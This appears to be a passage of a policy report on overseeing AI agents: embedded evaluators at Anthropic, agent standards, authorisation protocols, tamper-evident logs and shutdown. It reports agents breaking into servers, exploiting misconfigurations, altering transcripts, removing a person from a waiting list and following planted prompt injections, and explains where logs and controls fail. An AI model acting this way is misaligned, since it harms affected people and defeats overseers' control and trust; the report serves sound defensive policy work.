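Readers can follow part of the report from the data to the conclusion and look for mistakes. One of METR's estimates comes from benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Readers can also weigh METR's caveats that the benchmarks may overstate real progress because they measure tasks that are easy to verify, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

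Readers also have enough information to assess, and dispute, how METR handled weak evidence. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae notes that METR gave these answers very little weight, because staff had put little effort into them and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

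Trusting an assessor's judgement means accepting a conclusion because of who reached it and under what conditions. Readers have little choice but to do this with METR's statement that it saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR says that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study and that it is not confident in the conclusion. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the evidence. Another expert might well have read the same data differently, but outsiders cannot tell whether that is so.

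Even so, METR's judgement is worth much more than a company's unsupported claim. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report of August with the private version and other internal data, and said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR needed access to both versions to make that comparison, and was free to publish the result.

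Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him defending them on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. The second reason is a good one if METR is right that faster development is dangerous. But both reasons apply to the same kind of information, so readers cannot tell which redactions protect the public and which only protect Anthropic's lead. A second evaluator with the same access could at least report whether it reached the same conclusion.

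This study began before the October terms and is separate from METR's embedded team, so reports under those terms may be more open. But Anthropic counts information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and much of this study was about those subjects. Even narrow categories can cover most of the important evidence when a study is about the subjects they include.

### Money and staff

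METR accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, which avoids the problem of an auditor that wants to keep a paying client. It is funded by donations, and in August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. However, METR's *Featured Research* says that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens (free use of their models) for its work. Even an evaluator that doesn't need a company's money needs its cooperation to do this work, and both Anthropic and OpenAI choose which evaluators get access.

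OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz takes the refusal as a good sign about Goodfire's motives. But an evaluator still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company it evaluates if that company might one day buy it.

The teams are also very small. Apollo's six people will spend a combined 24 months of working time on four claims. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects METR's team at Anthropic to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, leave some areas unreviewed, and produce results that outsiders mistake for assurance about the whole company.

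Krell is right about coverage, but the review of Anthropic's argument about automated research shows that a small team can do good work on a narrow question. Such a team's findings apply only to the question it studied. Evaluators can also use AI models to read more, although the Hugging Face investigators could not fully rely on the models they used.

Evaluators that hold company secrets must also protect them. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. The incidents suggest that companies have some reason to fear leaks, and a larger evaluator with deeper access would be a more attractive target.

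### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A large bank knows more about its risks than any outsider does, so regulators place examiners inside it to spot dangerous risk-taking before it harms the public. The comparison explains why access matters, because AI companies also know far more about their models than anyone outside.

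Krell points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. Rotation makes it harder for examiners to grow too close to the people they watch. A bigger difference is that a bank examiner works for a public authority. The bank cannot choose its examiner, negotiate what the examiner may see or end the arrangement because it dislikes the findings. If the examiner finds a serious problem, the authority can order the bank to fix it. METR and Apollo work under contract and cannot order a company to fix what they find.

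METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic without the company's consent, whereas bank examiners' reports are normally confidential. But a bank regulator has less need to publish because it can act on its findings itself. An embedded evaluator can only inform people who might act, such as customers, legislators and the company's own board. Redactions at an AI company therefore harm the public more than secrecy at a bank does.

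One remedy would be to give the unredacted report to a public authority and publish the shorter version. California's November report proposes this for licensed verifiers of the largest developers. Readers still could not check the evidence themselves, but an authority with the power to act on it and no stake in the company's success would have seen it.

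## Which technical standards cover AI agents?

Auditors and embedded evaluators need criteria for judging an agent, and may look for them in technical standards. The European Union, the United States and Singapore published documents in 2026 that apply to agents. Most cover how companies should organise their work or secure their systems. None sets a pass mark for an agent's behaviour, so an airline's booking agent could comply with all of them and still refund the wrong people.

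### How a voluntary document gains force

A technical standard sets out requirements for a product, a service or an organisation, usually with methods for checking them. Experts write standards by consensus in international bodies such as ISO and IEC, and in the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. Many of these experts work for the companies that will apply the standard. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes guidance that companies often treat much like standards.

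*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that in a European standard "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. A company that ignores a "should" has not broken the standard, so an auditor cannot fail it for that.

Following a standard is normally voluntary, but it can bring legal benefits. Under the AI Act, the European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write a standard, then reviews it. If the standard accurately reflects the Act, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. Authorities then presume that a company following it meets the corresponding legal duties. The company must still comply with the Act, but it doesn't have to justify a method of its own in detail.

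Standards can also gain force without legislation. A government department can refuse to buy agents from companies that do not follow a particular standard. The airline can write a standard into its contract with the company that built the booking agent, and claim for breach if that company ignores it. After an accident, a court deciding whether the airline took reasonable care may compare its conduct with published guidance. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* expects NIST's guidance on agents to become a de facto standard even if it never becomes binding.

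### Four kinds of standard

Documents that all go by the name of "AI standard" can cover very different things.

| Kind | What it fixes | Example | What compliance tells the airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management process | How a company organises its work | ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 | The builder has procedures for finding and correcting faults |
| Interface | How software systems exchange requests | Protocols that connect agents to tools | The agent can work with the airline's database |
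| Security control | Technical limits on access and damage | The US agencies' practices of October 2026 | The agent has restricted permissions and staff can stop it |
| Measured behaviour | A test and, ideally, a pass mark | Singapore's testing kit, which helps companies design tests | How often the agent makes mistakes under test conditions |

An interface standard can help an auditor indirectly, because tool calls in a common format are easier to record and compare. But following the standard doesn't ensure that an agent takes the right action. For example, an agent can send a correctly formatted request to refund the wrong passenger.

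### What a management certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the main international standard for managing AI. An organisation with a certificate has shown an outside auditor that it has policies on AI, gives people responsibility for them, assesses risks and corrects the problems it finds. The organisation decides which of its activities the certificate covers, so an airline's certificate could leave out its AI booking agent.

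Even if the certificate covers the agent, the auditor has checked how the airline manages risk, not how the agent behaves. Two airlines could set very different limits on automatic refunds and both keep their certificates. The certificate still has some value, since an airline with no process for managing risk would probably take longer to notice a fault. A business customer that wants to know how the agent behaves should ask for the test results the process produced.

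Europe's first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, also deals with management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires from providers of high-risk AI, including governance, documentation and control of the system throughout its life. According to *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, companies already using ISO/IEC 42001 can use a mapping between their existing system and the Act's duties.

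The builder of the booking agent can ignore EN 18286 because the agent is not high-risk, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates the standard's effect on agents when it claims that the standard "changes everything". The standard matters more for an agent that screens job applicants, and the builder could not avoid the high-risk rules by dividing the work among several smaller agents. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat linked agents as one system if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose.

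Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging are due to follow. They are late, and the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to allow time to finish them, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. The EU's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists the standards' delay among the reasons why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. If the remaining standards also miss the new dates, companies will still have to comply but will have to work out for themselves how to prove it.

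### Why a general standard has no pass mark

Bisconti and Galisai argue that a standard for AI in general cannot set an acceptable error rate, because a rate of missed cases that would be tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards define the test methods and the form of the evidence, and that a profile for each sector set the thresholds. An airline profile, for example, might set a maximum rate of wrongful cancellations.

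The testing methods also have to allow for chance variation in a model's outputs. Bisconti and Galisai would require a second laboratory to confirm that the measured property stays stable when conditions vary within set limits, and to report a confidence interval. The laboratory would not have to reproduce the exact outputs.

Suppose a laboratory runs the booking agent through 1,000 cancellation requests and finds no wrongful cancellations. If the runs are independent and resemble real requests, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 0.3%. An airline that handles 10,000 requests a month might still have up to 30 wrongful cancellations a month. Somebody other than the laboratory has to decide whether that is too many. Without a sector profile, that decision falls to the airline or the agent's builder, and both have a commercial interest in using the agent.

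### NIST's agent initiative

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three pillars:

1. NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines to inform standards led by industry. It also promotes American leadership in international standards bodies.
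2. NIST works with developers to remove barriers to open protocols that let agents work together. The National Science Foundation, which funds research, invests in the security of the open-source software involved.
3. NIST researches how to authenticate and identify agents, and develops security evaluations that could help consumers compare products.

The initiative is mainly meant to increase adoption. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* argues that people will hesitate to use agents they cannot rely on, and also mentions "cementing U.S. dominance" in the technology. These aims give NIST good reason to make agents secure, but less reason to write a standard that many American products would fail.

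NIST began by collecting views. In January it published a request for information on agent security, which covered threats, technical controls, assessment methods and safeguards for agents in use (Collins, 2026, *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI*). The request closed on 9 March. A paper on agents' identity and authorisation drew more than 600 responses before comments closed on 2 April. NIST also planned sessions, starting in April, on barriers to adoption in particular sectors. In May, more than 400 people took part in a workshop on AI incidents.

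Two publications followed in October. By then an executive order had directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and NIST had renamed its centre to match.

On 16 October NIST and two security agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), issued ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls them the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of agents, although Singapore had published its framework nine months earlier. The agencies recommend:

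- giving agents the least access they need, on computers that staff discard after one use
- routing network traffic through a monitored gateway that permits only listed destinations
- preparing ways to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly
- assuming that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities"

Several of these practices address what went wrong at OpenAI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the agencies also advise organisations to confirm that they have contained an agent before it resumes work. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet a day after the company restarted its evaluations in July.

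The agencies also define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become one. The first attempt to break into OpenAI's package server would probably have qualified as a control incident or a near-miss.

The word "uninstructed" excludes some of the harm that agents cause. If a stranger plants text on a web page and it makes the booking agent refund a thief, the agencies count the agent as instructed, so the refund is not primarily a control incident. If the agent makes the same refund without any such text, it may be a control incident. The airline loses the same amount either way, and only a record of everything the agent read would show whether planted text caused the refund. A law that used this definition to decide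 which incidents must be reported could miss prompt injection attacks unless another rule covered them.

On 27 October NIST staff and a co-author from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, published ten design tenets for agents' identities. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST accepts that current standards and technology do not fully meet all of them. A detailed practice guide is still to come. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to revise its general guidance on incident response, perhaps with a separate part for harm that involves no cyberattack. Though useful, none of these documents is a standard that an auditor could use to certify an agent.

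### Singapore's framework, control by control

Singapore had gone further on agents in ordinary use. On 22 January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Compliance is voluntary, but the organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. IMDA groups its advice into four areas.

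The first is to assess and limit the risks before deployment. A company can restrict the agent's tools and data and make it follow a fixed procedure instead of letting it plan every step. The airline might require its booking agent to look up a reservation, state the cancellation fee and get the customer's consent before cancelling.

The second is to keep people accountable. Companies should divide responsibilities among their own teams and, by contract, with suppliers. They should require a person's approval at important points. Each request should be easy to digest and give its context, according to Mondaq's *Singapore's Framework for Agentic AI Systems*. Regular audits can show whether staff have begun to approve requests without properly reviewing them. IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously watch every task at scale.

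The third area is technical controls. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* lists several:

- logging the agent's planning and reasoning so that people can check them
- limiting its ability to write to databases
- connecting it only to trusted servers
- running any code it writes in a sandbox
- testing it before deployment

Inside Privacy's *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI* also suggests prompting the agent to assess whether it "understands" its instructions. This is a weaker check because the answer comes from the same model that may have misunderstood them. It may catch some mistakes, but an auditor should give it little weight.

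The fourth area covers the agent's users, who need information about what it can do and training in how to work with it.

LatticeFlow AI, a company that sells AI assessments, has reworded IMDA's advice as a list of separate controls. One is to enforce restrictions in the tools, especially for risky actions, instead of relying on instructions to the model. The booking agent's refund tool would then reject a forbidden refund even if the model had misread the policy or been manipulated by a stranger.

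On 14 October IMDA added a starter kit for testing agents. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*, the kit covers the result an agent reached and how it got there, including the tools it used, the data it opened and whether it respected its permissions. At the launch, IMDA's chief executive mentioned an Australian case in which an agent asked to book a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the customer got her place would have passed the agent.

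AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that IMDA announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms on the same day. Accreditation could give customers more confidence in a tester's competence. But the kit is a starting point for designing tests, so companies still have to decide which results are good enough.

### Could an auditor fail an agent for too much autonomy?

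All of these documents relate in some way to how much an agent may do without a person. The table paraphrases their approaches.

| Document | Limit on autonomy | Could an auditor fail the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None specific to agents; the company sets its own policies | No, but could fail the company for ignoring its policies |
| EN 18286 | None specific to agents; the provider of a high-risk system manages its quality | No, but could fail the provider's quality system |
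| Singapore's framework | Set procedures, and approval at significant checkpoints | No, because it is advice and the company decides what is significant |
| LatticeFlow AI's version of it | Permissions never exceed those of the person who authorised the agent | Yes, by comparing two lists of permissions |
| US agencies' ten practices | Least access needed; only listed network destinations | On network access, yes; on "least", only if someone has defined the task |
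| NIST's identity tenets | Minimal, temporary and revocable access; people involved when stakes rise | On revocation, yes; the rest needs definitions |

An auditor can check the rule on network destinations by having the agent's computer try to contact an address that is not on the list. If it connects, the control has failed. "Least access" is much harder to apply. The booking agent needs to issue some refunds, but whether it needs permission to issue one for £2,000 depends on how the airline defines its job, and a broad definition can justify almost any permission.

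These documents are voluntary, so even a clear failure to meet one has consequences only if a contract, a buyer or a law imposes them. The private standard AIUC-1 is closer to what an auditor needs because its assessors look for limits on the rate or value of an agent's transactions, though the operator still sets those limits.

A stricter version might read: "The agent shall not issue a refund above £200 unless an employee has approved that refund." Because this rule is precise, an auditor could compare every refund in the trace with the record of approvals and fail the agent for a single breach. But the agent could split a £2,000 refund into ten payments of £200 without breaking the rule, so the people who write it have to think of such cases.

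### Too slow or too early?

Europe's experience supports the complaint that standards take too long. Europe had no harmonised standard for high-risk AI in force when the summer's break-ins occurred, and the one that followed in October covers management.

Critics also object to who writes the standards. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that, of the 143 members it counted on the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI, 55% represented companies or consultancies (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). The group's *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that large technology companies are pressing for "permissive, light-weight standards" while civil society is outnumbered and short of money. The count is nearly two years old and does not prove that companies got their way. The consumer organisation ANEC says it worked on EN 18286 from the beginning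 (CEN-CENELEC, 2026, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*).

Outsiders could judge companies' influence more easily if they could see who had argued for what. The campaigners complained that there were no minutes and no list of participants. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) says that transparency is a principle of the standards bodies and part of a code of conduct that members must respect, but this is a poor substitute for minutes. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make the development of AI standards more transparent.

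Faster procedures may make the second problem worse. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that delayed AI standards could skip the final formal vote if a consultation on the draft went well. They would leave comments from that consultation for the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They also planned to have a smaller group finish the most delayed drafts. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. Small organisations are likely to lose most, because a large company can afford to return for the next version.

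Others worry that early standards would lock in bad practice. Bisconti and Galisai describe AI evaluation methods as immature. Benchmarks often reward superficial pattern matching, and a small change in the data can sharply reduce a model's score. If a standard written in 2025 had required developers to test agents one at a time, a company could have complied with it and still missed the cooperation among hundreds of agents that made the Hugging Face attack possible. Companies would also have had a reason to keep using the outdated test, since it would have protected them legally.

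This is a strong argument against fixing behavioural tests and thresholds for many years, but a weak one against standards for records and emergency controls. However agents develop, investigators will need to know which model ran, what it read and which tools it called. Bisconti and Galisai would require logs of this information, with synchronised clocks and protection against tampering. Such logs would have helped with the altered transcripts that METR and Redwood found at OpenAI. Standards bodies could now make these requirements binding on anyone who claims compliance. They could also give each behavioural test an expiry date, so that companies cannot rely on it after agents have changed.

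## How can an agent be identified, its authority limited and its actions recorded?

Logs help an investigator only if they show which agent acted, for whom and with whose permission. After the break-in of July 2026, Hugging Face needed a week to learn whose agents were responsible. Engineers already have good methods for identifying agents and limiting their authority, but few agents on the market use them, and none of these methods can force an escaped agent to identify itself.

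*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that anyone who deals with an agent should be able to verify that it is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person and that this person has permitted the action. If an agent buys the wrong ticket and the customer disputes the charge, for example, the airline needs to know whether software placed the order, whom to refund and whether the customer had allowed the purchase.

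Knowing which model an agent runs on is not enough to identify it. The hundreds of agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on only two models. *Provable Authority* (2026), which proposes a protocol for checking an agent's authority, cites research proposing that each running copy of an AI system carry an identifier linking it to an accountable party.

### Why a shared password is not enough

Many people give an agent their own password, as NIST's *Back to the Future* describes. The service then records everything the agent does under the user's name, so nobody can later tell the user's actions from the agent's. The user also can't withdraw the agent's access without changing the password.

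Developers often use an API key instead, a string of characters that gives anyone who holds it access to a service. These keys tend to give broad access and stay valid for a long time, and people leave them in configuration files and logs. In May, OpenAI's agents exploited similar carelessness by Hugging Face users.

NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or organisation that operates it. Much of the technology for this exists. With OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets an app read someone's calendar without their password, a server can issue an agent a token for specific tasks. An extension called DPoP ties the token to a private key, so someone who copies the token cannot use it without the key.

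### One purchase, step by step

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, applies these ideas to shopping. Suppose a traveller tells her own agent to buy a return ticket to Lisbon in the first week of May for no more than £200, then goes to bed. The airline, now the merchant, has to decide whether to trust an agent it doesn't control. Under the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the purchase would go roughly as follows.

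1. The agent repeats back what it understood and drafts two mandates, which are digital permissions. One covers what it may buy and the other how it may pay.
2. A screen run by ordinary code, with no language model involved, shows the traveller the terms. She confirms with a fingerprint, for example, and the software signs both mandates with her private key. The mandates name the agent's public key, so another agent that stole them could not use them without the matching private key. They should also expire as soon as the task allows.
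3. The agent finds a flight for £185, and the airline sends it a signed description of the order.
4. The agent signs two further mandates for that exact order with its own key. Each contains a hash of the order, a short string calculated from its contents, so nobody can substitute another flight without breaking the match.
5. The company that holds the traveller's card details checks her payment conditions, including the £200 limit, and issues a payment token for the purchase.
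6. The airline checks the signatures, the hash and her conditions on the flight. If everything matches, it takes the payment through its processor, and both return signed receipts.

If the airline's software cannot determine whether a condition has been met, the airline can refuse the order until the traveller returns and approves it herself. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code to perform all these checks, because a language model might misread a condition or follow planted instructions.

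The checks limit the damage from a bad decision but do not prevent the decision itself. An agent misled by text planted on a travel site might buy a £199 ticket with a 14-hour stopover, and every signature would still be valid. It could not, however, spend £2,000 or pay a company the traveller had ruled out.

How well a signature proves consent also depends on who signs. In one version of AP2, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key instead of the traveller's, and it may also run the consent screen. If the traveller later denies having approved the purchase, the main evidence against her comes from a company that might otherwise have to pay.

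A more serious weakness is that a mandate could be reused. If five airlines each accepted the same £200 mandate, the traveller could lose £1,000. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse a mandate unless it has received a rejection, but the specification also treats the agent as a potential attacker, and an attacker would ignore the rule. The airlines cannot see one another's sales, so the card company is better placed to refuse the second payment. *Provable Authority* reports that Lan and colleagues have proposed enforcing single use in AP2. The paper's own protocol would reserve the money against the customer's limits before issuing a single-use credential.

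AP2 also does not establish who the agent is, according to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, a vendor's guide. A mandate shows that the traveller authorised whoever holds a certain key. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol identifies the agent by adding its signed identity to its web requests.

### Withdrawing permission

If a user changes her mind about what an agent may do, she has to revoke its permission unless it has already expired, and the companies that might accept it have to find out. Two Internet-Drafts, which are proposals without the status of a standard, handle this differently. *Delegated Agent Authorization Protocol* (2026) has services check online whether a permission is still valid, while *AAP* (2026) would pass notice of a revocation between organisations within a fixed time.

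Each approach has a drawback. If news that an agent's permission has been withdrawn takes up to five minutes to spread, the agent may still buy a ticket in that time. An online check can work almost at once, but sales stop if the checking service fails, and its operator can see where each agent shops. Short expiry times avoid both problems for a single purchase. They suit a long-running agent less well, because someone or something has to keep renewing its permission.

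### When one agent calls another

Agents often pass work to other agents. An airline's booking agent might be allowed to refund up to £200 and to pass larger cases to a refunds agent with a limit of £1,000. If the refunds agent obeyed every request, the booking agent could get around its limit by asking it to issue larger refunds.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, has a rule against this. An agent that works for another may do only what both have permission to do. When the booking agent calls the refunds agent, the refunds agent's limit for that request is therefore £200.

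Cryptography can partly enforce limits on an agent's authority. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes credentials that an agent can narrow but not widen when it passes them on. However, a language model may determine how much authority the agent requests in the first place. If the agent requests and receives too much, the cryptography will enforce limits that are too broad.

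Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. An agent may need to read passport details for one task and send email for another, but it should not email the passport details to a stranger. The survey describes a system called Bounded Agents that keeps a history of each session and rejects forbidden combinations. AP2 does not yet specify how one shopping agent could pass a mandate to another, so a purchase involving several agents needs rules from outside AP2.

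### Profiles, registers and unfinished standards

The World Economic Forum wants organisations to write an authorisation profile for every deployment of an agent. The profile's seven sections cover the agent's identity, its working context, its authority, the controls that enforce its limits, the test evidence, incidents and changes, and the people who approved it. An airline that used the same agent for bookings and staff rotas would write two profiles, because the agent needs different permissions for each job. For now a profile is only a document, but the Forum hopes it will develop into a form that software can read and enforce.

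Together, the profiles could serve as a register of the organisation's agents, similar to the one Britain's data protection regulator has suggested. A register links an identifier to a responsible owner, which would have helped the hotel in the earlier example find out whom to contact about the break-in. But a hotel in Spain cannot search a British airline's internal register. For agents that operate across borders, the Forum suggests an "agent passport" that other organisations could verify. Somebody would have to vet the entries behind it, since false names would help dishonest operators look respectable.

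NIST's work starts with agents inside organisations. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project to show how existing standards can identify an agent, limit its access, link it to a user and record its actions. They left agents from untrusted outside sources for later, so the initial project would not cover the traveller's agent. Starting inside organisations is sensible because a company can control its own agents, but it leaves out the agents that websites have the most trouble identifying. They also asked how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. NIST's identity tenets of October call for minimal access but do not settle that question. In mid-November, the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still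 listed the project as seeking comments.

Other bodies are working on outside agents. In April the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body known for passwordless sign-in standards, set up a group on agent authentication and took AP2 and a Mastercard design as starting points for payment standards. Its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* page acknowledges that service providers cannot yet reliably validate an agent's identity. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, launched a group on trust and identity in July with the backing of 54 governments, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* Neither body can require companies to adopt what it produces.

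### What agents on the market disclose

The 2025 AI Agent Index has the best figures on current practice. Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 facts about each of 30 agents from public documents and websites, and gave the developers four weeks to correct mistakes.

| Finding | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Publishes a stable name and network addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| Signs its web requests cryptographically | 1 (ChatGPT Agent) |
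| Looks like an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection | 6 |
| Has no documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |
| Has no clear public statement on how it treats websites' access rules | 16 |
| Documents a way to pause or stop it | 20 |
| Acts autonomously with no documented way to stop it | 4 |
| Has no public information on outside testing | 23 |

They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%). The share was much higher for safety, where 135 of 240 entries (56%) were empty. Business agents lacked 66% of their safety entries, browser agents 60% and chat agents 44%. Claude Code was the only product with information on all eight safety topics.

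An empty entry does not prove that a company does nothing, since it may well test its agent without publishing the results. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents themselves, only four developers sent substantive comments, and the data stops at the end of 2025. The figures on identification are stronger evidence of a real gap, because a website can check an agent's signature or network address only if the developer publishes the information needed to do so.

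Some developers deliberately avoid identifying their agents. Browser Use advertises that its agent gets past systems that block bots and browses "like a human". Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because its Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an AI assistant fetching a page for someone works just like a human assistant, so rules for automated crawlers should not apply to it. The comparison is somewhat persuasive when an agent opens one page for one person, but less so for a product that can visit thousands of sites at once. It is also weaker because a human assistant can say whom they work for when asked.

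### How a log can show tampering

Identity tells an investigator whose agent acted, but she also needs a record that nobody has quietly edited. A hash function *H* turns any text into a short string. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different string, and in practice nobody can find two texts that share one. A log can use this to chain its entries together. Writing ‖ for "joined to", suppose the booking agent's log has three entries:

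| Entry | Hash stored with it |
|---|---|
| 1. Looked up reservation | *h*₁ = *H*(entry 1) |
| 2. Refunded £2,000 | *h*₂ = *H*(*h*₁ ‖ entry 2) |
| 3. Emailed the customer | *h*₃ = *H*(*h*₂ ‖ entry 3) |

An employee later changes the refund to £200. An auditor who recalculates *h*₂ gets a string that differs from the stored one. If the employee replaces *h*₂ too, *h*₃ no longer matches, because it was calculated from the old *h*₂. To hide the change, the employee has to replace every hash from the altered entry onwards.

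An outsider with partial access may be unable to alter the log undetected, but the operator can do it easily. The airline could rewrite all three entries, calculate new hashes and hand over a chain that passes every check. If the software never logged the refund, entries 1 and 3 would still form a valid chain. The *Delegated Agent Authorization Protocol* includes a chained log of this kind, and other designs could use one too, but the chain alone cannot stop a dishonest operator from falsifying or omitting entries.

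An outside witness makes it possible to detect a rewritten log. Suppose the airline sends its latest hash to an independent body every midnight, and that body records when it arrived. If the airline later rewrites entries covered by that hash, its new chain will no longer lead to the hash that the witness holds. The witness never sees the entries, only the hash, which is 64 characters long if the airline uses the common SHA-256 function. The airline can still rewrite entries made since the last midnight without being detected, so sending a hash every minute would give better protection.

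A witness of this kind cannot detect an action that was never logged. To find one, an investigator needs a record that someone else made. For an AP2 purchase, the merchant, the card company and the payment processor can each keep signed mandates or receipts, and a receipt with no matching log entry shows that the log is incomplete. When an agent reads a file on the operator's own server, there may be no outside record. Specialised hardware can provide evidence of which program wrote the log, but not that the log captured everything. The logging software must also run where the agent cannot access it, as the altered transcripts at OpenAI showed.

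### Stopping an agent

Someone who discovers that an agent is misbehaving can revoke its credentials, halt its process and try to undo what it did, but each of these measures is incomplete.

| Measure | What it stops | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials | New actions at services that check them | Open sessions, and any other credentials the agent has collected |
| Halt the process | That running copy | Other copies, sub-agents elsewhere, and requests already sent |
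| Undo actions | Effects that someone can reverse | Data that others have read, emails, and money that has left the account |

Revoking an agent's credentials is usually a sensible first step, because it also affects copies and sub-agents that use the same ones. Sub-agents with their own credentials must be handled separately. The Delegated Agent Authorization Protocol would revoke permissions down the whole chain of delegation. That can cause problems when several customers share a sub-agent, so VERA, a design described in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, cuts the link between two agents instead. If the airline shuts down its booking agent, the shared refunds agent can keep working for anyone else who has validly authorised it.

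Undoing an action is often the hardest part. The airline can restore a cancelled reservation if the seat is still free, and it can ask a customer to return a refund, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a customer's passport number to a stranger. Similarly, halting the Anthropic model that published a malicious package would not have removed the package from the outside systems that ran it. The World Economic Forum therefore wants stricter limits on irreversible actions, and wants organisations to test before release whether they can pause an agent, cut off its access and reverse its work.

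Identity also determines how precisely anyone can stop an agent. Staufer and colleagues found that customers of some business platforms cannot stop a single agent and must either stop all their agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Biometric Update reports that the company disabled both models for everyone for 18 days because it could not verify users' nationality in real time. California's proposed emergency shutoff could be equally imprecise.

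A complete shutdown works only on copies of a model that somebody controls. Once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can run a copy, and the developer cannot recall it. Services can still refuse agents that run on the model if they can recognise them.

### How much should others be able to see?

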